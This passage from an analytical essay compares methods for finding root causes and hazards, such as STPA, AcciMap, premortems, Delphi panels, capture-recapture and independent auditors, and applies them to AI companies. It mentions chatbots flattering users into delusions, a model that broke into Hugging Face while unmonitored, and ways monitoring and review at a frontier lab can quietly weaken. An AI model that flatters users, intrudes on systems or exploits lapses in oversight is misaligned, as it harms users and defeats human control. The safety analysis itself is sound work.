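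The result also depends on which causes the diagram includes, which harms count, and what replaces the old arrangement. A trainer whose diagram contains only data and rewards can't discover that the target matters. Some users of GPT-4o felt they had lost a friend when OpenAI removed it. If that loss counts as a harm equal to the others, the release test scores zero because it causes as much harm as it prevents, while dropping the target still scores 1.0. Managers who replace a target for daily users with one for hours of conversation may prevent no harm.

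Popa (2016) explains in *Collingwood and Manipulability-based Approaches to Causation* that James Woodward's interventionist account defines a direct cause relative to a chosen set of variables. X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else in the set stays fixed. In a diagram with only the target and the flattery, the target is a direct cause, but it stops being one when the ratings are added. The choice of variables doesn't affect whether dropping the target would reduce flattery.

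Franklin-Hall (2016) also objects, in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, that interventionism recommends explanations that are either too low-level or so high-level that they are almost vacuous. The test for depth is vulnerable to the second complaint. Closing the company would prevent delusions and lost sleep under both conditions and score 2.0, higher than anything in the table. Most people would reject "the company exists" as a root cause because its chatbot also does good. That is sensible, but the formula accounts for this good only if somebody decides which benefits to include and how much each is worth.

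### What different investigators could agree on

Measuring the effect of changing a suspected cause is the part of identifying a root cause that can be objective. OpenAI could train the same model with and without users' ratings and measure how much each version flatters people. A trainer, a regulator and an economist should all accept the result, whatever they hoped for. Laws and business models are much harder to experiment on, but we can ask the same question about them, and rough evidence could come from comparing companies that charge a flat fee with companies that earn more when people use their chatbots more.

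An experiment could measure how many people sleep badly or miss a discontinued model, but people have to judge whether those harms count, and how much compared with a psychotic episode. They can give better or worse reasons for these judgments, and lawmakers and courts sometimes make them. A person's position influences these judgments in legitimate as well as illegitimate ways. For example, a parent whose child was harmed isn't biased merely for listing that harm.

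Investigators also have to decide what to treat as normal. The Swedish investigators knew about the bed shortage but treated it as normal because it was so common. AI companies could treat usage targets the same way, because so many software firms have them. An outsider may be more willing to ask what would happen without the targets. But any condition can seem abnormal to someone, so investigators have to take some conditions for granted to finish their work.

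Once investigators agree on the harms and on what counts as normal, they can test whether something is a symptom by fixing it and seeing whether the problem returns in another form. If the economist is right about chatbots, a company that fixes its rewards but keeps its usage targets will eventually produce another habit that holds people's attention at their expense. If several years pass without one, the trainer was right to treat the rewards as the root cause.

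## Which methods find what one position misses?

One way to learn that an investigator stopped too early is to see whether the problem returns, but that can take several years. Engineers, psychologists and statisticians have devised quicker ways to widen a search, but researchers have tested only some of them, and mostly outside AI. Each method also addresses only some of the ways position distorts a diagnosis. A checklist may remind an engineer to think about managers, but it can't give her data that another company keeps secret or protect her job if she reports what she finds.

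### Five whys and root cause analysis

Taiichi Ohno, who developed Toyota's production system, taught staff to ask "why?" five times. In his example, a machine stopped because an overload had blown a fuse. The machine was overloaded because a bearing was dry, and the bearing was dry because a pump delivered too little oil. The pump was weak because its shaft had worn, and the shaft had worn because the pump had no strainer to keep out metal scrap. A new fuse would have restarted the machine for a while, but a strainer would keep scrap from wearing the shaft again.

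Asking "why" five times counters the habit of stopping at the first familiar cause. It does little to fill gaps in expertise, because each answer comes from what the person asking already knows. It also follows a single chain of causes, and five is an arbitrary place to stop.

Hospitals use a longer procedure called root cause analysis. A team collects records, interviews staff, reconstructs the sequence of events, lists causes and proposes changes. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally et al., 2017) describes several weaknesses. The procedure's name suggests that there is a single cause. Hospital staff often do the work with little training or time, sometimes under pressure from people with a stake in the result. They usually study one incident in one organization, so they may miss a fault that many hospitals share. They also often settle for weak remedies, such as more training.

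Most of these objections concern interests and accountability, which a better diagram wouldn't change. The paper is a critique based on earlier research, so it doesn't measure how many causes such an analysis misses.

### Mapping the whole system

Jens Rasmussen, who described investigators' stop rules, also devised *AcciMap*. An analyst places the causes of an accident on levels that run from equipment and staff up through company managers to regulators and government, then draws lines to show which causes contributed to which. An empty level prompts the analyst to look for causes there, which helps when people have investigated only what their own department can fix. Salmon, Hulme and colleagues, in *The big picture on accident causation*, call AcciMap arguably the most popular method in the accident research literature.

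Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a theory that accidents happen when the people and machines controlling a system fail to keep it within safe limits, which can happen even if every part works as designed. Investigators use her method *CAST* after an accident, while *STPA* (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis) applies the same theory in advance. STPA mainly addresses skill, because it makes specialists in one component examine how the components affect one another.

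*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes STPA's four steps. The analyst first decides which losses to prevent and which states of the system could lead to them. She then diagrams who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back to the controller. Next, she looks for control actions that could be unsafe, and finally for the circumstances that could produce them.

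Suppose an analyst applies STPA to a general-purpose chatbot. The loss is serious harm to a user's health, and the hazard is a long conversation in which the model reinforces a delusion. In one control action, the company's safety system interrupts the conversation and directs the user to human help. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) lists six ways a control action can go wrong.

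| Fault | Unsafe control action | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The system never interrupts | Its detector looks for attackers, not people in distress |
| Incorrect | It gives a crisis number for the wrong country | It guesses the user's location |
| Mistimed | It interrupts after five hours | It scores each message separately |
| Wrong order | It closes the chat before offering help | Engineers built the two functions separately |
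| Prolonged | It refuses to discuss sadness for weeks | Nothing tells it that the crisis has passed |
| Stopped early | It offers help once, then resumes the flattery | The safeguard weakens as the conversation grows |

Each row suggests a requirement. The third, for example, suggests that the detector should assess whole conversations. Lawsuits and press reports had already described the harm when this example was written, so it can't show that an analyst would have found the problem in 2024.

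Much of the result also depends on the first step, listing losses. Rismani and colleagues define a loss as the violation of something a stakeholder values, which is broad enough to include a user's loneliness. But an analyst who lists only losses to the company, such as stolen code, could complete all four steps correctly without producing the table above.

### Do independent analysts agree?

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) tested AcciMap, CAST and a newer method, AcciNet, with 30 people who work in safety. They analysed a crash in Arizona in March 2018, in which an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and repeated the analysis four weeks later. The researchers gave them the causes. For AcciMap, the participants placed 37 causes on eight levels and drew the links between them. For CAST, they matched 17 causes to parts of a control diagram and classified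 each one.

The researchers measured agreement by the *hit rate*, the share of answers in one analysis that also appeared in another. They considered anything above 80 percent acceptable.

| Method | Same analyst, four weeks apart (mean) | Different analysts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 56% | 42% |
| CAST | 54% | 57% |
| AcciNet | 55% | 42% |

The low figures in the first column suggest that not all disagreement comes from position. After a month, the analysts reproduced only a little over half of their own answers, though their jobs had presumably stayed the same. With CAST, two analysts agreed with each other about as well as one analyst agreed with her own earlier answers. Lasting differences between people could explain more of the disagreement with AcciMap, especially over how causes connect, where the median hit rate between analysts was only 27 percent.

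The comparison is rough, because the second column covers only ten of the more experienced analysts, and CAST's shorter list may have made agreement easier. The experiment also left out finding the causes, the step where position should matter most.

*Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compares four published analyses of the 2014 sinking of the Sewol, a South Korean ferry. The researchers in each analysis had identified the causes themselves. The causes overlapped by 65 percent between the two studies that used Leveson's approach and by 38 percent between the two AcciMaps. The overlap between the two methods was only 8 percent. The choice of method therefore seems to affect which causes people report, although the methods also describe causes in different terms, which would lower the overlap.

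In a thesis on AcciMap, Branford had several people independently analyse the same accident. Each result differed from the others and from the experts' version. Some differences didn't matter, and clearer guidelines could have removed others. But some were important and arguably unavoidable, because the method requires judgment.

Analysts can also agree and be wrong, so researchers have compared trained users' answers with those of experts. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021), in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, found only moderate agreement for AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet, and judged it unsatisfactory. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, tested STPA against two other methods for predicting risks. Analysts using STPA predicted the most risks, but all three methods had weak to moderate reliability and validity.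 Expert analyses are an imperfect standard, because if the experts share a blind spot, a newcomer who notices what they missed will score lower.

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* warns that combining unreliable analyses adds false alarms as well as real causes. Suppose there are 20 real hazards, and each of two analysts independently finds half of them and adds five false ones. Together they would find about 15 real hazards, but they would also list ten false ones if none of their mistakes coincide. Combining their lists could be worthwhile when a missed hazard might kill people and a false one takes an afternoon to check, but not if every item led to an expensive safeguard.

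### Applying the methods to AI companies

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (June 2026), Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary frontier developer whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. They based the company's safeguards on real developers' published documents. They rejected fault trees, partly because fault trees trace harm to parts that fail, and a gradual loss of control may not start with a failure.

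One of the methods, STECA, looks for gaps in a written plan. It found about 50 points to resolve. The published documents describe access controls and monitoring in some detail, but they often don't identify who is in charge. They name nobody with the authority to pause or restrict the AI, and nobody who assesses catastrophic risk. One role has the power to expand an AI's deployment temporarily, but no role has the matching power to reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that real companies may have people with these responsibilities without saying so.

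One hazard found with STPA is that safeguards don't match what a model can do. A safety team might notice the danger but shut the model down too late because approval took too long or an alert sat in a queue. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for the Hugging Face break-in when it said it had underestimated its model. The similarity is encouraging, but a hazard worded this generally would fit many incidents.

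The third method, FRAM, examines how ordinary work can weaken safeguards without anything breaking. Engineers might grant exceptions to access rules while reviewers have more code to check and analysts delete alerts that rarely find anything. Each change is reasonable, but together they weaken several safeguards. Reviewers may also read the agent's explanation before its code and then look for what the explanation led them to expect.

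Tests of the model alone would be unlikely to reveal these problems. However, nobody has shown that the analysis found something a lab's staff had missed, because Carlucci and colleagues had no access to a lab's operating records. They assumed substantial monitoring of internal agents, but nobody was monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. They also defined losses from the developer's perspective to keep the analysis manageable. They acknowledge that other analysts would probably have drawn a different diagram and found different hazards.

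*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts that help analysts find AI-specific ways to lose control, and applies them to a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI to monitor chats. The framework assumes the system exists and doesn't address whether anyone should train more capable ones. A company that used only this kind of analysis could improve every safeguard without considering whether to build the model.

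Analysts have begun to use language models for some of this work. Carlucci and colleagues had one suggest loss scenarios. This can save time, but it can also skew which scenarios people consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that itself performs STPA. The hazards included a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report released with unresolved errors. A lab that used its own model to look for hazards in that model would also lose much of the independence that a second analyst provides.

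Several other methods have been recommended but not comparably tested. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the people most familiar with each part of an AI system identify its risks, because no single role is likely to know the whole system. This addresses missing data directly, but the paper illustrates it with one example. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) proposes replacing guesses about likelihood and impact with 64 observable factors, such as whether anyone has tested for bias. That could make assessments more consistent, though whoever selects the factors still decides what to leave out. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) suggests STPA for dangers that arise through feedback between parts of a system.

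A recommendation can also depend on which qualities the reviewers value. *Models and methods for collision analysis* compared eight methods on the Uber crash and recommended AcciMap, based on criteria that included theory and practicality. In the later test on the same crash, analysts agreed more closely when they used CAST.

### Imagining failure and arranging dissent

The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the *premortem*, in which a leader tells the team to imagine that its plan has already failed badly. Each person writes down reasons for the failure alone, and the leader then collects one from each person in turn. Because the assignment is to find faults, people can criticize the plan without the risk of seeming disloyal that they may face in an ordinary meeting. The method therefore mainly addresses accountability and interests within the team. Writing alone also keeps the first speaker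 from influencing everyone else's answers.

In 2007 Klein wrote in *Harvard Business Review* that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. He cited a 1989 paper, *Back to the future*, by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, but it doesn't support a claim about correct reasons.

In a premortem, people treat an event as both past and certain. Mitchell and colleagues varied these two features separately. Moving the event into the past made little difference. When people treated the outcome as certain, they wrote longer explanations, and a larger share of their reasons described specific events. Certainty may therefore prompt more ideas, but the experiments did not test whether the reasons would turn out to be true.

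In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem more directly. They asked 178 people to evaluate a plan for a flu epidemic, using a premortem or one of several other approaches. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan more than the other approaches did. Lower confidence is useful if people are overconfident, but it doesn't show that they found the plan's real weaknesses. For example, a group of blast engineers could have held a premortem about a bombing plan without mentioning fire.

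*Devil's advocacy* gives one person or subgroup the job of attacking a proposal and its assumptions. In *dialectical inquiry*, a second subgroup also builds a rival proposal from opposite assumptions. Ian Mitroff, who helped define the error of solving the wrong problem, advocated dialectical inquiry. Both methods target assumptions that colleagues share, which usually come from their common training or interest in an agreed plan.

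In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared the two methods with consensus in groups of MBA students working on a business case. Both forms of organized conflict led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. The consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to keep working together, which may explain why organizations don't use the other two methods more often.

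In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation alone, while the results for dialectical inquiry were less clear. But a colleague assigned to play devil's advocate can only raise objections that occur to her. In a 2001 experiment, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people facing someone who really disagreed had more original thoughts than people facing an assigned devil's advocate. A lab is therefore likely to learn more from a critic who sees different evidence, such as a clinician who treats distressed users, than from an engineer who argues against her own view.

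### What 272 experts could agree on

A *Delphi study* pools people's judgments without a meeting. Participants answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. Anonymity protects junior participants from pressure by senior ones, and a broad panel can combine different data and skills.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such exercise described here, with 272 experts from 37 countries and three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts judged 24 AI risks over the next five years and gave 18 of them at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, which could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy.

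The risks with the highest expected severity were AI with dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. For dangerous capabilities, the average chance of catastrophe was 21.5 percent if organizations took no new measures and about 12 percent if they made practical, cost-effective efforts. Even with those efforts, the average chance of catastrophe was at least 5 percent for each of the 24 risks. The panel considered users and the public the most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility to general-purpose AI developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

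Saeri and colleagues list the type of employer for 227 experts. Nine (4 percent) worked for frontier AI companies, 12 for governments, and more than two-thirds for universities or other research organizations. Participants needed professional experience or research publications, so members of the public could not join simply because they had used AI or been harmed by it. The panel therefore included few people from the organizations it held most responsible, and nobody specifically to represent those it judged most vulnerable.

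The experts also selected themselves. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, only 20 percent completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. As in the 2024 survey of AI researchers, worried people may have been more likely to answer. An average can also hide disagreement. If one-fifth of a panel says 80 percent and the rest say 5 percent, the average is 20 percent, an estimate that no one on the panel gave.

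Each expert rated severity only for risks within their own expertise, so different people judged different risks. For example, 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm and 163 in AI's lack of transparency. People who specialize in a risk may understand it better, but they may also have chosen the subject because it worried them.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and note that subject experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. They are somewhat reassured by forecasting platforms whose estimates were broadly consistent within an order of magnitude. This is a loose check, since estimates of 2 percent and 20 percent would count as consistent.

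A larger panel would not have made up for risks missing from the list, because nobody could rate a risk outside its 24 categories. All 24 came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose compilers had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. One compiler, Peter Slattery, was also on the core team of the Delphi study. The list had no "all other risks" category like the one in the fault-tree experiments. Agreement among the 272 participants is therefore no evidence that the list was complete.

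The severity scale had gaps too. It covered ten kinds of harm, from physical injury to loss of privacy, but had no separate entry for psychological harm. That may have affected the rating for overreliance on AI, a category that includes emotional dependence. Overreliance ranked 20th for severity among the people who rated it, but eighth when everyone on the panel chose their top three concerns without using the scale. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the rankings may differ because the scale omitted something experts cared about, or because people gave extra weight to dangers outside their own field.

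### Estimating what nobody has named

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, then catching a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch suggests how much of the population the first batch contained. Hazard analysts can use the same method, called *capture–recapture*, with two lists of hazards.

Suppose one team names 20 hazards and another independently names 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it found half of all hazards, its 15 imply a total of 30. In general, if the teams name *n*₁ and *n*₂ hazards and share *m*, the estimated total is

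*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together the teams named 25 different hazards, so about five remain unnamed. This estimate assumes that a hazard on one list is neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Teams with similar training notice the same things, so their lists overlap more than the estimate assumes, while teams that divide the work produce lists that overlap less. The table shows how the estimate changes in each case when the true total is 30.

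| Relationship between the teams | In common | Named by either | Estimated total | Estimated unnamed | Actually unnamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 25 | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| Similar training | 14 | 21 | 21.4 | 0.4 | 9 |
| Different specialties | 5 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 0 |

The teams with similar training would conclude they had found almost everything when they had missed nine hazards, while the specialists would keep searching after they had found everything. For a dangerous technology, searching too long is usually safer than stopping too early, though it can waste a lot of time.

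The estimate also leaves out any hazard that neither team could have found. If the first row had 20 more hazards that were invisible from both positions, the teams would still name 20 and 15 with 10 in common, and the estimate would still be 30. But the true total would be 50, with 25 hazards unnamed instead of five. In 1955, two groups of blast engineers could have produced reassuringly similar lists that both omitted mass fire. A contractor who studied fire for civil defence would have been more useful than a third group of blast engineers.

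Small disagreements about wording also change the estimate. If a reviewer decides that two of the ten matches pair different hazards, the overlap falls to eight and the estimated total rises to 37.5. The reviewer will have to make many such decisions when analysts describe hazards at different levels of detail, as users of STPA and AcciMap do.

Software engineers have tested the method on documents with known faults. In a 2000 study, Lionel Briand and colleagues found that estimates tended to be too low when few inspectors took part, and recommended using at least four. Even then, an AI company should treat the result as a minimum. A high estimate is a good reason to keep looking, but a low one doesn't justify stopping unless the teams had different data, skills and employers.

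### Letting outsiders look

Outside checks can correct for an organization's interests and missing data, while diagrams and meetings mostly can't. How well these checks work depends on who selects the outsiders, who pays them, what they can see and whether they may publish.

In open-ended testing, people explore a model without a fixed list of questions. This helps when the company lacks the skill to anticipate a failure, but it only works if someone investigates testers' vague concerns, even when the model has passed every formal test. Testers noticed that something was slightly off about ChatGPT's April 2025 update, and OpenAI released it anyway.

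Incident reports come from people who see what happens after an AI system is released. American aviation has a model for protecting those who report. NASA, which doesn't discipline pilots, collects the reports and removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional mistakes that people report. This kind of system can reveal new hazards, but like an incident database, it misses those that nobody recognizes. For example, a person whom ChatGPT has drawn into a delusion may not realize that anything is wrong.

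Carlucci and colleagues recommend regular reporting on whether a lab's safeguards still work. A lab could track how much AI activity it monitors, how long staff take to act on an alert, and how many exceptions to its access rules have accumulated. It would publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence. An outsider could then see a gradual decline that no single incident reveals.

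The best evidence on who should pay an auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published the results of a two-year experiment there in 2013. At plants chosen by lottery, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

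The experiment is strong evidence that independent assignment, payment and checks can make auditors more honest about a danger that has already been named. It changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of payment. It also concerned pollutants that everyone already knew how to measure, so it didn't test whether auditors would discover a danger nobody had named.

| Arrangement | Independence it preserves | What remains exposed |
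|---|---|---|
| Open-ended testers whom the company hires | Freedom from its standard tests | The company selects them and decides what to do with their findings |
| Confidential incident reporting | Protection from the reporter's employer and regulator | Nobody reports what they don't recognize |
| Evaluator whom the company pays | Separate management and perhaps different skills | Future contracts depend on the company |
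| Evaluator who works inside the company | Separate management, if another body employs them | Access may depend on the company, and they may adopt its priorities |
| Evaluator whom a public body assigns and pays | Income and choice of questions | The evaluator may lack access or share the lab's training |

Dario Amodei's proposal to put outside evaluators inside every frontier company would help with missing data, since they could notice training runs that no public document mentions. It would do less to limit the influence of the company's interests if the company could end the arrangement after a critical report or block the report's publication. None of the companies that SaferAI scored had ruled this out. An evaluator who used to work for the lab might also keep its habits of thought, even if paid independently.

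### Ranking the methods by evidence

This ranking puts methods tested in field experiments on real organizations first, then methods tested in laboratory experiments, then exercises that nobody has checked against an outcome. A high rank means there is good evidence for what the method does, but it may do less than its users hope. Asking people to extend a fault tree would rank near devil's advocacy because it also had some success in experiments.

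| Rank | Method | Distortion it addresses | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independently assigned and paid auditors | Interests | A randomized field experiment found far fewer false reports |
| 2 | Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry | Shared assumptions | Experiments found better decisions, with clearer support for devil's advocacy |
| 3 | Capture–recapture | None directly; it estimates what is missing | Tests on known software faults, with estimates often too low |
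| 4 | STPA, CAST and AcciMap | Narrow skills and a focus on one level | Several tests found weak to moderate reliability or validity; STPA listed the most risks |
| 5 | Premortem | Pressure to support a plan | An experiment found lower confidence, not more correct reasons |
| 6 | Delphi study | One group's data and skills | A large AI panel, with no outcomes yet to check it against |
| 7 | Incident reporting and open-ended testing | Missing data, unfamiliar failures | Practical experience, but no controlled comparison described here |
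| 8 | Five whys and root cause analysis | Stopping at the first cause | Wide use, and substantial criticism in health care |
| 9 | Role-based risk mapping and the 64-factor assessment | Scattered knowledge, subjective scores | Proposals with examples |

Incident reporting should be used more than its rank suggests. It is the only method in the table designed to keep collecting evidence from people a deployed system has already affected, and neither an expert panel nor a better diagram can replace that evidence. STPA's rank could also change quickly. A lab could give two teams the same internal records, have one use STPA and the other the lab's usual review, and compare which confirmed hazards each team found first.
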